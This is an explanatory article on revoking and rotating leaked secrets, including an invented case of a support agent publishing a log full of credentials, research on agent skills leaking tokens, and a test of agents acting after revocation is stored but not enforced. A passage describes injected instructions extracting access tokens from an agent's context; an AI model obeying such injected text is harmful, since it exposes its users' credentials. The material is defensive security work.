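# Revoking and Rotating Leaked Secrets: What It Repairs, What It Cannot, and How to Design for It

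## What revoking a secret can undo

Revoking a password, key or similar value makes the systems that used to accept it refuse it. Security teams revoke a value when they know or suspect that a stranger has a copy, and they usually issue a replacement to the people and programs that need one. The stranger still has the old copy but can no longer use it to gain access. This works for values that matter only because some system accepts them. It does nothing about a leaked diagnosis or trade secret, which a stranger can use just by reading it, and a single leak often contains both kinds of secret.

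### A leaked debugging log

Suppose a company that sells medical supplies online answers customer questions with an *agent*, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database search or a reply to a support ticket. A customer writes that her payment failed. The agent investigates, writes a debugging log along the way, and attaches the whole log to a ticket that anyone on the internet can read. The log contains:

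- an API key, the string with which the company's software identifies itself to its payment provider;
- a session token, which the customer's browser presents to the shop so that she need not log in again on every page;
- her card number;
- her name and her diagnosis;
- the unpublished formula from which the company calculates its prices;
- an engineer's note on a flaw in the shop's software that nobody has patched yet.

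All six are *secrets* in the broad sense of the word: information whose disclosure to the wrong party does harm. Security engineers often use the word more narrowly. In the podcast interview SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026), McDaniel reserves it for anything one can write as plain text that grants access when used. The clearer name for that narrower class is *credential*: a value that grants access because some system accepts it. The system that checks the value and decides is the *verifier*. (The US standards institute is stricter. NIST's *Glossary* keeps "verifier" for an entity that confirms a person's identity, and "credential" for the record that ties an identity to whatever the person logs in with. An API key identifies a program, so the wider sense is more useful here.)

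The API key in the leaked log can harm the company because the payment provider's server accepts it, so revoking the key prevents further use. Revocation can't help with the customer's diagnosis in the same log, because the harm comes from an employer or insurer learning it.

1. Does the harm need a verifier to accept the value?
2. Can someone change what every such verifier accepts?
3. Does the old value then still tell its holder anything?

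If the answers are yes, yes and no, revocation makes the stranger's copy worthless.

| Item in the log | Needs a verifier? | Can someone change what every verifier accepts? | Does the old value still tell anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Yes, the payment provider's server | Yes, the provider | No |
| Session token | Yes, the shop's server | Usually, though sometimes with a delay | Rarely; some tokens carry readable account details |
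| Card number | Yes, for a fraudulent payment | Mostly; the bank issues a new number | A little, such as which bank she uses |
| Name and diagnosis | No | Does not arise | Yes, all of it |
| Pricing formula | No | Does not arise | Yes |
| Note on the flaw | No, but it needs unpatched software | Does not arise; a patch does a similar job | Yes, how the flaw works |

Revoking the card number may not stop every misuse of it. The bank can make the payment network refuse the old number, which ends the obvious fraud. But if the shop's telephone staff let callers prove who they are by quoting the card from an earlier order, those staff are verifiers too, and the bank doesn't control what they accept.

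Replacing a leaked pricing formula, unlike replacing a key, leaves the old one useful to a competitor who has read it. The competitor still knows roughly what the company's costs and margins are, and the new formula will probably resemble the old one. Information like this is *non-reissuable*. The harm comes from what people learn from it, so no issuer can cancel it and hand out a replacement.

The note on the flaw fits the scheme least well. No system checks the note, so strictly the harm needs no verifier. But it does need a running copy of the software that still has the flaw, and engineers can patch the software. Patching does much of what revocation does for the API key, but the note remains useful to anyone who finds an unpatched copy or the same mistake in another program.

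### A password reused at another site

Now suppose the log had also contained the customer's password for the shop, and that she uses the same password for her email. The harm clearly depends on a verifier accepting the password, but the second question covers every verifier, and here there are two. The shop can reset the password in its own records within seconds. The email provider keeps separate records and will go on accepting the old password because nobody has told it about the leak. The shop cannot change those records and most likely does not know that they matter.

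NIST describes long-term authentication secrets as ones that let an attacker impersonate someone "until they are manually reset". A reused password has to be reset separately at every site that accepts it, and only the customer can finish doing that, provided she remembers all the sites. For the purpose of revocation, a password that three sites accept is three credentials, so it makes little sense to call it "revoked" without saying where.

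Even after someone changes a leaked password everywhere she used it, the old password may help a stranger guess the new one, for example if the old one was her dog's name followed by 2025. Using a different long, random password for each site avoids both this problem and the need to change the same password in several places.

Encryption keys can fail the test at an earlier step, because the harm may not need a verifier. Suppose a stranger has already copied an encrypted backup and then finds its key in the log. He can decrypt the backup on his own computer without going through a verifier. The company can re-encrypt its own copy under a new key, but he can still read his.

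### Revocation, rotation, expiry and deletion

People use these four words loosely during an incident, and the confusion can leave a working credential in a stranger's hands.

*Revocation* means making verifiers refuse a credential they used to accept. *Rotation* means issuing a new credential, moving every legitimate user to it and revoking the old one. *Expiry* means that verifiers stop accepting a credential after a date the issuer set in advance, whether or not anyone has noticed a leak. *Deletion* means removing the leaked copy from the place where it appeared, which does not affect whether verifiers accept the credential.

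Microsoft's *Secrets lifecycle management* also treats rotation, revocation, deletion and expiry separately, but "deletion" there means retiring a secret that nobody needs any more and removing the access it gave, not taking down a ticket.

"Rotation" is the most confusing term because it can mean putting a new value into service, perhaps on a regular schedule, with or without revoking the old one. DZone's *The Art of Protecting Secrets* tells readers that after a leak "rotation does nothing; it's revocation that matters", which is right only if rotation leaves the old value working. A manager who hears "we've rotated the key" should therefore ask whether anyone has since tried the old key to check that it no longer works.

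The company's first impulse will probably be to delete the ticket. This does very little about the API key, because the payment provider's server will still accept it from anyone who copied it. Software repositories show how hard it is to remove every copy of a secret. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that even after a developer rewrites a project's history to remove a secret, it may survive in other people's clones (their local copies), forks (separate copies on the platform), cached pages and pull requests (proposed changes that refer to the old version). An administrator can clear the caches and pull requests, but nobody can remove the secret from another user's clone, and a colleague who updates an old clone and uploads it can put the secret back in the repository. Rewriting the history can also draw attention to the secret, because anyone with an older clone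 can compare the two histories and see what is missing.

For *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, Pack (2024) planted decoy cloud keys on GitHub and got the first alerts of attempted use within minutes. He advised deactivating a leaked key and generating a new one, because sites like the Wayback Machine archive public pages and make it impossible to take a posting back.

For leaked credentials, GitHub puts revocation or rotation first and adds that rewriting the history may not be worth doing. Not every developer works this way. In *Pushed by Accident*, Krause, Klemmer and colleagues (2023) asked 109 developers how they had dealt, or would deal, with secrets leaked in source code. Just over half (54.1%) named renewing or revoking the secret, 17.4% named cleaning the project's history, and 11.0% named removing the secret from the current code while leaving the history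 alone. Some of those answers were hypothetical, but the researchers also interviewed 14 developers who had been through a real leak, and three of them had neither revoked nor replaced the secret.

The diagnosis cannot be revoked, so the company's main remedy is to remove copies. This is worth doing thoroughly because each copy removed may mean one fewer reader. ramimac.me's *Removing sensitive data from a Github repository* (2022) gives a procedure for health data. If the data is in a pull request, the owner asks GitHub to delete the request and clear its cache, then makes a fresh clone and checks that the offending version can no longer be retrieved. If the data has reached the main branch, the owner first has to record every place it appears and freeze all work on the code. These steps cannot undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read the file.

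### Where an agent leaves copies

Deleting the ticket is an even weaker remedy when an agent wrote it, because the ticket is unlikely to be the only copy. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a credential can spread once it enters an agent's context, the text the model reads when choosing its next action. The credential can end up in the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, code the agent writes, error reports, messages to other agents, and tool calls, which are the agent's requests to run tools.

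After that, an ordinary model error could be enough to expose the credential, as could a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent reads. If it is a *bearer credential*, one that works for whoever holds it, it can then be used from anywhere, long after the agent has finished. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which has built a product to keep credentials away from agents. They based their list on an analysis of how such systems are built and did not count how often each copy occurs.

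In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted leaks through one of these routes. They studied skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. They took a random sample of 17,022 skills from one marketplace, searched the text and code for suspicious handling of credentials, and ran the 3,156 candidates in a sandbox stocked with fake credentials. Three reviewers then examined every skill that behaved suspiciously and confirmed leaks in 520, about 3% of the sample. Carelessness caused the leaks in 437 of those skills. These 437 had 1,371 separate faults, 1,007 of which involved printing sensitive values to the screen or a log.

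Programmers have always printed credentials while debugging. On a developer's own machine, the printed line mostly scrolls past. Agent software captures a script's printed output and adds it to the model's context, so the agent can repeat the credential to anyone who asks. One skill for Google's office software printed both access tokens it had obtained, and the researchers confirmed in the sandbox that injected instructions could extract them. The invented log is an ordinary example of the same problem, except that the agent also published its output.

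Chen and colleagues also found that credentials which developers had deleted from their original repositories survived in more than 50 forks. Such copies remain usable until the owner revokes the credential, which makes them harmless. Similarly, revoking the API key once at the payment provider disables the copies in the agent's memory, history and error reports, along with any that nobody knows about. The diagnosis is probably in the same places, but it can't be revoked, so the company has to find every copy.

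### Why the repair is only partial

Say the agent posts the log at 9:00. At 9:40 a stranger uses the API key to download last month's payment records. The company notices at 10:30 and revokes the key at 11:00. The *exposure window* runs from the leak until the last verifier rejects the credential, so here it lasts two hours, or slightly longer if some servers are slow to apply the revocation.

The loss has three parts: whatever the stranger does with the key during those two hours, the lasting value of the information he took, and what it takes to replace the key. Revocation stops only the use of the key, and only from 11:00 on. It cannot recall the payment records, which the stranger now has and which cannot be reissued. So a credential can pass all three questions even when the things it gave access to do not.

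Something similar happened in August 2025 to Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites. Attackers copied the text of its customer support cases from a Salesforce system connected to Drift, a Salesloft product. The copying took just over three minutes, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben. The news site The Record places the theft between 12 and 17 August. Salesloft revoked all of Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, at least three days after the theft.

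Like the invented log, the stolen text mixed credentials with other data. Cloudflare searched it and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity involving them and rotated them all, so the repair looks nearly complete for those credentials. The same support cases held customers' email addresses and phone numbers, which Cloudflare could not reissue.

An exposure window can also last for years. In 2017 somebody pushed a credential for a Toyota data server to a public repository, which put the accounts of 296,019 customers at risk. Krause and colleagues report that Toyota took more than five years to invalidate it. Revoking the credential protected those customers from then on, but it could not show whether anyone had already used it.

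Replacing a leaked credential takes work even when no outsider has used it. Of the 14 developers whom Krause and colleagues interviewed, six said the leak had made extra work for their team and three reported financial damage. In three cases, outsiders also had to renew customer and client secrets. Sometimes people expect so much disruption that they don't revoke the secret at all. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, says that 64% of the valid ones it detected in 2022 still worked four years later, and attributes this to fear of production outages. That explanation is the vendor's own, but it is plausible for a key that dozens of programs depend on.

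Decades ago, pay-television companies also had trouble replacing compromised secrets. After pirates broke their early decoders, manufacturers moved the subscriber's details onto a removable smartcard, so that the next break would require replacing only the cards. The makers of one system, VideoCrypt, expected to replace the cards every six months, which would have given pirates little time to profit from a forgery. But new cards for a large audience were expensive, so companies sent them out as seldom as they could. To prepare for such difficulties, the UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00006 Managing secrets* requires engineers to have a response plan, rehearse it, and find out beforehand how regenerating a secret will affect their systems.

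## Cancelling a leaked credential, type by type

How soon a revocation takes effect depends mostly on how the verifier checks the credential. Some verifiers look it up on every request. The payment provider in the example probably keeps a table of live API keys, and once an engineer deletes a key from it, the next request with that key fails.

Other verifiers check the credential itself without looking anything up. The issuer writes an expiry date into the credential and signs it digitally, so any server with the issuer's public key can confirm offline that it is genuine and hasn't expired. Cancelling the credential at the issuer doesn't change the stranger's copy, so these servers keep accepting it until it expires. The issuer can stop it sooner only by sending each server a *denial list* of credentials to refuse despite their valid signatures.

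Offline checking is fast and keeps working when the issuer's database is down, but it lengthens the *revocation delay*, the time from the order to revoke until the last successful use. An *access token* is a credential, usually short-lived, that lets a program act within stated limits. If a token lasts an hour and the company orders its revocation ten minutes after issuing it, the stranger may be able to use it for another fifty minutes, or less if the denial list reaches every server before then.

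Lookups can also be slow to reflect a deleted key. A worldwide service keeps copies of its database in many places, and its servers often reuse a recent result instead of checking again. When someone deletes a key from one copy, the others take time to update, which engineers call *eventual consistency*. *Troubleshoot IAM*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to verify that a change to access rights has spread before they rely on it.

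### API keys

An API key is normally a random string that the provider looks up, so revoking one ought to be quick. Joe Leon and his colleagues at the security company Aikido tested this on Google's keys (Leon 2026, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*). They created a key, deleted it, and kept sending three to five requests a second until no valid answer had come back for several minutes. In ten trials over two days, the shortest delay before the key stopped working was nearly 8 minutes, the longest nearly 23, and the median around 16. But Google told users in the deletion dialog that the key could no longer make requests.

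The key's success rate didn't fall steadily either. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, presumably because some servers had received the change and others hadn't. In five more trials, the team sent requests from three of Google's cloud regions at once. Over the whole delay, the median success rate was about 49% from the American and European machines and 22% from the Asian one. Leon couldn't explain the difference from outside Google.

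Ten trials aren't enough to establish the maximum delay. The team also limited its request rate to avoid burdening Google's servers, and a faster sender might have found a lagging server for longer. But the delay doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of Google's size, because service-account keys, which Google issues to programs, stopped working in about 5 seconds, and a newer type of key for Google's Gemini models took about a minute. Leon doesn't give the number of trials for either figure. Older keys for Google's Maps and BigQuery services had the same long delay as older Gemini keys, so the delay seems to depend on the type of key.

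Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Bitdefender, another security company, reports that, according to Aikido, Google considered the behaviour intentional and a fix infeasible. On 22 May 2026 Google reopened the report and gave it P0, its highest priority.

Since then Google has been moving Gemini users off the older keys, though mainly because of a different flaw. Developers had published keys on web pages for harmless purposes such as displaying maps. In February 2026 Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, reported that nearly 3,000 of these keys had silently gained access to Gemini. According to its *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini began rejecting older keys that had no restrictions on their use on 19 June, and Google planned to extend this to all older keys by September. The replacements are "auth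 keys", each tied to a service account. According to the copy of Google's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google can block these quickly when it detects a leak.

In mid-September the documentation still gave September as the cutoff, according to a change log at Tech Dev Notes. The migration does not help with an older key that gives access to Maps or BigQuery. By early October there was no public sign that Google had shortened the delay for those keys, or that anyone had repeated the test. Until someone repeats it, Leon's advice to treat deletion as a 30-minute operation and watch for use of the key throughout seems sensible.

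Amazon's delay is much shorter. Leon cites researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who found that AWS accepted access keys for about four seconds after they were deleted.

Some of the exposure window passes before anyone orders the revocation, because the person who finds a leaked key often can't cancel it. Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be disabled or being disabled within sixty seconds of discovery. According to OffSeq's summary of the proposal, *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (2026), each key would name its issuer, and anyone who holds the key could have it revoked by sending it to the issuer's revocation address, without logging in. A malicious finder could shut down the key owner's software this way, so the proposal includes a quarantine mode to reduce that risk.

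The identity-software company Ory already offers something similar for its own keys. According to Ory's *Revoke API Key (self-service)*, the holder needs only the full key to revoke it. Neither scheme can make verifiers apply the revocation faster. With Google's older keys, someone who found a leak and reported it immediately would still have missed Honea's target by many minutes.

Revoking an API key also doesn't cancel any new credentials the stranger created with it. The company has to find and revoke those separately.

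### Passwords and the sessions they opened

A website checks the password when someone logs in, so a reset blocks future logins with the old one. It may not remove a stranger who has already logged in, because after login the site checks only his session token, often for weeks. If the customer in the example changes her password but the shop doesn't end her account's existing sessions, the stranger can stay logged in without the new password.

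So the site also has to end every session, which many sites offer as "sign out of all devices". If it keeps sessions in a table, deleting the rows works at once, apart from any delay in updating copies of the table. If it uses signed session tokens that its servers check offline, the tokens may keep working until they expire. A common compromise is to store one date for each account and refuse any session that began before it. Every server then has to look up that date, but the site doesn't need to keep a record of each session.

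Two other things can survive a reset. The stranger may have connected another program to the account, and that program has its own credentials. He may also have changed the recovery email address or phone number, which would let him reset the password again. The customer uses the same password for her email, where the shop sends its reset link, so she should secure the email account first.

### OAuth access and refresh tokens

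OAuth is a protocol that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The medical-supplies company might use it to let its agent read a support inbox. The mail provider's *authorization server* issues the agent an access token, which the agent sends with each request, and often a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Access tokens commonly last minutes or hours, while a refresh token can last for months.

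Refresh tokens may be hard to avoid for agents. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that a long-running task may continue after its first access token expires. The agent or the software around it then needs a way to get another.

If both leak and the company revokes only the access token, the stranger may be able to use the refresh token to get a new access token. The company therefore needs to cancel the refresh token or, better, the whole *grant*, the permission from which both tokens came. The mail provider usually lists grants under a heading such as "connected apps". If the secret that the program uses to identify itself to the authorization server has also leaked, the company needs to replace it.

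Under RFC 7009, the internet standard for revoking these tokens, the program sends the unwanted token to a dedicated address at the authorization server. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. A server that supports both should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant when it revokes a refresh token, but it need not cancel the refresh token when it revokes an access token.

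Under RFC 7009, the server returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for an invalid one, so the code doesn't confirm that the leaked token was revoked. A script that accidentally cuts off the token's last character would report success and leave the real token working.

After the authorization server cancels an access token, the token still works until the mail server stops accepting it. If the mail server checks the token with the authorization server on every request, access ends almost immediately. If it saves the answer for five minutes, access can last that much longer. If it only checks the token's signature offline, the token works until it expires. Most access tokens are bearer credentials, which anyone who has them can use, but some also require a key that the legitimate program keeps.

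### Signed tokens such as JWTs

The most common format for offline checking is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. It has a header, a set of statements (whom the token is for, what it allows, when it expires) and the issuer's signature over both. The statements are usually encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who obtains the token can read them, even after it expires.

Ory's self-service system doesn't revoke JWTs or macaroons because both are stateless, so there is no stored record to mark as cancelled. Macaroons are signed tokens to which a holder can add further restrictions.

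To cancel a JWT before it expires, an issuer has to bring back some of the lookup that JWTs avoid. It can give each token an identifier and send servers a list of the identifiers to refuse. The list stays fairly short because an entry can be removed once its token expires. But a server that misses an update will keep accepting the leaked token. Some servers also accept tokens for a few minutes after they expire, in case the servers' clocks are wrong.

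The more drastic option is to replace the signing key. Once servers drop the old public key, they reject every token the issuer signed with the matching private key, including those of legitimate users. Servers may cache the old public key for hours, so even this isn't always quick.

If the signing key itself has leaked, replacing it is the only adequate remedy. Anyone who has the key can make new tokens in any user's name with any expiry date, and a denial list can't include their identifiers in advance.

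### Temporary cloud credentials

Cloud providers issue temporary credentials so that programs needn't keep permanent ones. On AWS, a program typically gets them by *assuming a role*, which is a named set of permissions. According to AWS, these credentials last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. Other temporary credentials can last up to 36 hours.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether anyone can revoke temporary security credentials. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that they stay valid until they expire and nobody can revoke them. *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* states that customers can revoke them but must also change the permissions behind them. The mechanism is the same in both documents. A credential stays valid until it expires, but AWS checks its permissions at every request. If an engineer removes all the permissions,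 whoever holds the leaked credential can't do anything with it, though the change may take a few minutes to take effect.

Removing permissions from the role may not be enough, because a storage bucket can have its own policy that grants the user access. AWS will then allow the request unless the engineer has explicitly denied it.

AWS also has a button for cutting off a role's current sessions. The button attaches a rule that denies all access to sessions that began before a cutoff, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that begin while the rule is still spreading. The rule affects everyone using the role, so legitimate users have to log in again and may lose unsaved work. An engineer who knows which session leaked can write a narrower rule for that user or session.

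Anyone who assumes the role after the cutoff gets a working session, so an intruder who still has the credential he used to get in can come straight back. Netskope, a security vendor, warns that temporary credentials can also keep working after the permanent key that produced them is cancelled. The company therefore has to cancel both. Sometimes it can't, because AWS offers no way to change the permissions of certain temporary credentials created by an account's root user, the owner login with full access. AWS recommends not creating them.

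### TLS certificates

A TLS certificate ties a website's name to a public key. The certificate is public, but the matching private key is secret, and the site uses it to prove its identity to browsers. Someone who steals the private key and can intercept a visitor's traffic can pose as the site. A new certificate for the old key wouldn't stop them, so the owner has to generate a new key pair, get a certificate for it, and ask the certificate authority that issued the old certificate to revoke it.

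Industry rules give the certificate authority 24 hours to revoke the certificate once it has evidence that the private key has leaked. It is harder to notify the verifiers, which are the browsers of everyone who might visit the site.

Certificate authorities publish lists of revoked certificates, but these grew too long for browsers to download routinely. Browsers then began asking the authority about one certificate at a time, through a protocol called OCSP. This slowed page loading and revealed to the authority which sites people were visiting. The authorities' servers also failed often enough that most browsers loaded the page if they got no answer. Revocation checks matter most when an attacker can intercept a visitor's traffic, but such an attacker can usually block the OCSP query too, and most browsers would then accept the revoked certificate.

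Chrome stopped making these queries for most sites more than a decade ago and relies on a short list of revocations that Google considers important. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. Firefox is more thorough. It regularly downloads a compressed record of revoked certificates and consults it on the user's computer, so a network attacker can't block the check. Outside browsers, many scripts and devices never check for revocation.

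Because revocation is so unreliable, the industry has turned to shorter certificate lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a public certificate in stages. It was 398 days, fell to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt also issues six-day certificates without revocation information, reasoning that a revocation list would take effect little sooner than the certificate expires.

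Shorter certificate lifetimes help even when a browser doesn't check for revocation and nobody has noticed the theft. But 47 days is still a long time for a stranger to have a working key. Frequent renewal also has to be automatic, and if it fails, the site will be unavailable in browsers that enforce the expiry date.

Even after revocation, someone who recorded a site's traffic years ago can decrypt it with the stolen private key if the site used an older method of agreeing on encryption keys. Current versions of TLS prevent this.

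| Credential | What to cancel | What can survive | How long the cut takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The key, at its issuer | Other credentials the stranger created with it | Often seconds; about 8 to 23 minutes for older Google keys in Leon's test |
| Password | The password at every site that accepts it, and all open sessions | Connected programs, altered recovery details | Next login for the password; sessions may last until they expire |
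| OAuth refresh token | The whole grant, if possible | Access tokens already issued | Usually quick |
| OAuth access token | The access token and the refresh token behind it | New access tokens, if the refresh token still works | Almost immediate with a lookup; otherwise until expiry |
| Signed token (JWT) | Its identifier, through a denial list; the signing key if that leaked | Readable contents | Until the list reaches the last server, or until expiry |
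| Temporary AWS credential | Its permissions, and the credential that produced it | Sessions that begin after the cutoff | Under a minute to a few minutes |
| TLS certificate | The certificate and its private key | Acceptance by software that doesn't check; some recorded traffic | Up to a day for the authority to act, then hours, or until expiry |

### Why an acknowledgement does not prove enforcement

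RFC 7009 itself recognises that some servers may receive a revocation later than others. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, ask what evidence would show that the last server has caught up. They consider agents that reach their tools through *gateways*, servers that check an agent's authority before passing on its request. Each gateway keeps its own copy of that authority. The issuer sends a revocation to a few receivers, and each receiver forwards it to the gateways it is responsible for. The researchers divide the process into six stages:

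- **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** the sender puts a signed notice in its queue.
- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** the receiver verifies the notice and stores it.
- **C4:** every gateway starts refusing the credential and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** no forbidden action takes effect through any of those gateways during a stated period.

They call a revocation complete only when there is evidence for C0, for C4 at every gateway, and for C5. Evidence from the stages in between shows progress but cannot establish that the revocation is complete.

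Their proof compares two cases with identical records up to C3. In one, every gateway refuses the credential. In the other, a receiver has stored the notice but can't reach one of its gateways, which still accepts the credential. A monitor that sees only the records up to C3 must give the same verdict in both cases. If it declares the revocation complete, it is wrong about the second case, but otherwise it can never confirm the first. The argument would fail if gateways reliably refused everything after losing contact with their receiver. Without that guarantee, a "delivered" status doesn't prove that a credential has stopped working.

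The researchers then created this failure on 16 rented machines, with eight gateways and two receivers responsible for four gateways each. They ended a session in Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server, which sent a revocation notice to both receivers. Both acknowledged and stored it, but a firewall rule blocked only the second receiver's connections to its gateways. The researchers then sent 225 calls, each meant to write a file or a database row. The gateways let 112 through, and all 112 took effect. No calls took effect with normal delivery or after the researchers removed the firewall rule.

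The researchers fixed the fraction, 49.78%, in advance by assigning exactly 112 of the calls to the second receiver's gateways. A different assignment would have produced a different number. The identical count in all 30 rounds, and again in a repeat of the experiment on a second set of machines, means little for the same reason. The result shows that real changes to files and databases can continue while the sender's and receivers' records look perfect, but it can't show how often revocations fail this way in real systems.

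Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent running on a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini. They revoked its authority just after its first tool call and let it carry on. In 20 runs with normal delivery, it made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs with the faulty delivery, it made 344 further calls, all of which got through, and 145 changes took effect. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because an agent that meets a refusal may stop or try something else. The agent passed the benchmark's own check in only 4 of the study's 60 runs, which included some with no revocation, but an agent can still do a lot after a revocation is stored and before it is enforced.

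Delivering the notice by more routes can narrow the gap. In a simulation where a fifth of the notices' direct routes were blocked, adding an independent repair route left 0.9 wrongly accepted calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways polled a shared log. With half the routes blocked, the repair method needed more messages than the researchers had allowed for in advance. No protocol can deliver a notice to a gateway that is cut off. Such a gateway will stop accepting the credential only if the credential expires or the gateway refuses all calls while out of contact, which also stops legitimate work.

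### Confirming that a credential is dead

The most direct test of whether a credential has been revoked is to try it against the service that accepted it. The request should be harmless, such as reading an account name, and the tester should send the same request with the replacement credential. If both fail, the cause may be an outage or a mistyped address. An "invalid key" error is better evidence of revocation than "too many requests", which a working key can also produce.

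The test must reach the verifier itself, not a cached answer. Ory's example script for revoking a key sends the old key for verification with an instruction to skip the cache, and reports an error if the key is still valid. For OAuth, the tester should try the old access token at the service and the old refresh token at the authorization server, since one may still work when the other doesn't. For a TLS certificate, the owner can check that the authority's revocation list includes the old certificate and that every server is using the new one, but browsers that never check the list may still accept the old certificate.

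One refusal is weak evidence that a key is dead when some servers lag behind. In the trial where 5% of requests succeeded a minute after deletion, a single test at that time would have had a 95% chance of being refused even though the key still worked on some servers. If each request had an independent 5% chance of reaching a lagging server, the chance of *n* refusals in a row would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% only at 59 requests. Real requests aren't independent, as the regional differences show, so it is better to test from several places and to continue past the longest delay measured for that type of credential.

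Logs can show use that the tester's own requests would miss. The time of the last successful use gives a lower limit on the revocation delay. Refused requests are harder to interpret on Google's cloud, because its console groups requests with any deleted key under one "unknown" label. Leon notes that such a request might come from an attacker or from a forgotten program still using an unrelated old key.

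For a system with many gateways, the company should ask each one for a receipt and then check that nothing forbidden has happened since. Liu and colleagues compared this kind of check with simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it gave seven false completions. Waiting for receipts from all gateways still gave five, because some cases included forbidden actions or lacked the evidence to rule them out. Their full test gave none, though they had designed the cases themselves.

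Even the full test covers only the gateways on its list. If a contractor set up a ninth gateway and nobody recorded it, all eight receipts can be correct while the stranger's copy of the credential still works at the ninth.

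## Replacing secrets in the right order

Companies easily lose track of which programs use a credential. A forgotten program stops working when its credential is revoked, so engineers prefer to deploy the replacement everywhere before revoking the old one. After a leak, this order can help an intruder, who may be able to use the old credential to get the new one.

### Planned rotation

Suppose the medical-supplies company's payment key hasn't leaked, and the company wants to replace it only because it is three years old. An engineer would:

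1. list every program that uses the key, such as the checkout page, the support staff's refund tool and a monthly bookkeeping script;
2. get a second key from the payment provider while the old one still works;
3. move each program to the new key and check that it runs;
4. watch the provider's records for any further use of the old key;
5. revoke the old key.

Both keys are valid until the last step, so every program has a working key throughout. TechTarget's *Rotate AWS access keys to boost cloud security* gives much the same procedure for Amazon's cloud, which allows each user at most two access keys. A team that never finished its last rotation cannot add another key until it finds out what still uses the oldest one.

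By monitoring use of the old key, the engineer can find programs left off the list. The monitoring has to last longer than the longest gap between any program's runs. If the bookkeeping script runs on the first of each month, a week without activity mid-month is little evidence that the old key is no longer needed. AWS's *How IAM users can manage their own access keys* recommends checking that a key is no longer in use, then deactivating it before deleting it, because engineers can quickly reactivate the key if something breaks.

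Engineers have good reason to fear outages from cancelled credentials. Cloudflare once released a feature that showed when a service token (a credential for a program) was last used, so that customers could safely delete unused ones. The release accidentally overwrote other data about the tokens and invalidated some customers' tokens. Two of the affected accounts ran parts of Cloudflare's own service, which began to fail.

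### Emergency rotation

If the key has leaked, the planned procedure lets the stranger keep using it until every program has switched to the new one. The company should usually revoke the leaked key first and then find the programs that need the new one, some of which it will identify because they fail.

Whether the outage is the lesser harm depends on what the key opens. An hour without card payments costs the company some sales, and many of those customers will come back. In the same hour, a stranger with the payment key could download every payment record, and the company can't get those back. The outage may be the greater harm if the key opens very little or keeps a hospital's equipment running. If the provider lets the company limit the old key to taking payments, and only when used from the company's own servers, the checkout page can keep working while the stranger loses access to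 the records.

The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects, chose to risk an outage in March 2026 after attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner. Only a small number of its projects used Trivy's automated build step, but the foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* reports that staff disabled every outside build step they had allowed because of a "verified creator" label, and warned projects that their builds might fail.

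### Which credential to cut first

When several credentials leak together, revoking them in the wrong order can let an intruder regain access. Suppose the leaked log also contained an administrator's access token, A, which allows its holder to read the company's secret store, a protected database that holds two keys. Key B opens the customer database. Key C controls the company's cloud account and can be used to create more keys. The intruder has already used A to copy B and C.

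The customer database seems the most urgent, so the company starts with B.

| Time | What the company does | What the intruder can use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Puts a new B in the store and revokes the old one | A, C and the new B, which he reads with A |
| 10:40 | Puts a new C in the store and revokes the old one | A, the new B, the new C, and D, a key he made with the old C |
| 10:50 | Revokes A | The new B, the new C and D |

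By 10:50 the company has dealt with all three credentials on its list. The intruder still has the customer database and the cloud account, and now he also has a key that nobody at the company knows about.

Starting with A gives a different result.

| Time | What the company does | What the intruder can use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Revokes A and checks that it no longer works | The old B, the old C and perhaps D |
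| 10:40 | Revokes C | The old B and perhaps D |
| 10:45 | Revokes B | Perhaps D |
| 10:50 | Lists the keys that C has created since the leak and revokes D | Nothing, unless he used D to create more |
| 11:00 | Puts a new B and a new C in the store | The same |

The programs that need C are down for twenty minutes, and those that need B are down for fifteen. The company should therefore first revoke any credentials that can read or create others, then revoke the rest, and then look for credentials that someone created in the meantime.

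This order works because the intruder needs a live credential to obtain a new secret, and the company never puts a new secret where a live stolen credential can read it. To find the order for a larger system, an engineer can draw an arrow from one credential to another whenever the holder of the first can read or create the second. Here the arrows run from A to B, A to C and C to D, so A comes first.

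Sometimes the arrows form a circle. If C can also create administrator tokens, an intruder can use C to create a new one when only A is revoked, or use A to read C's replacement when only C is revoked. The company has to revoke both before it issues anything new. If it can't revoke them together, it can take the secret store offline until both are revoked.

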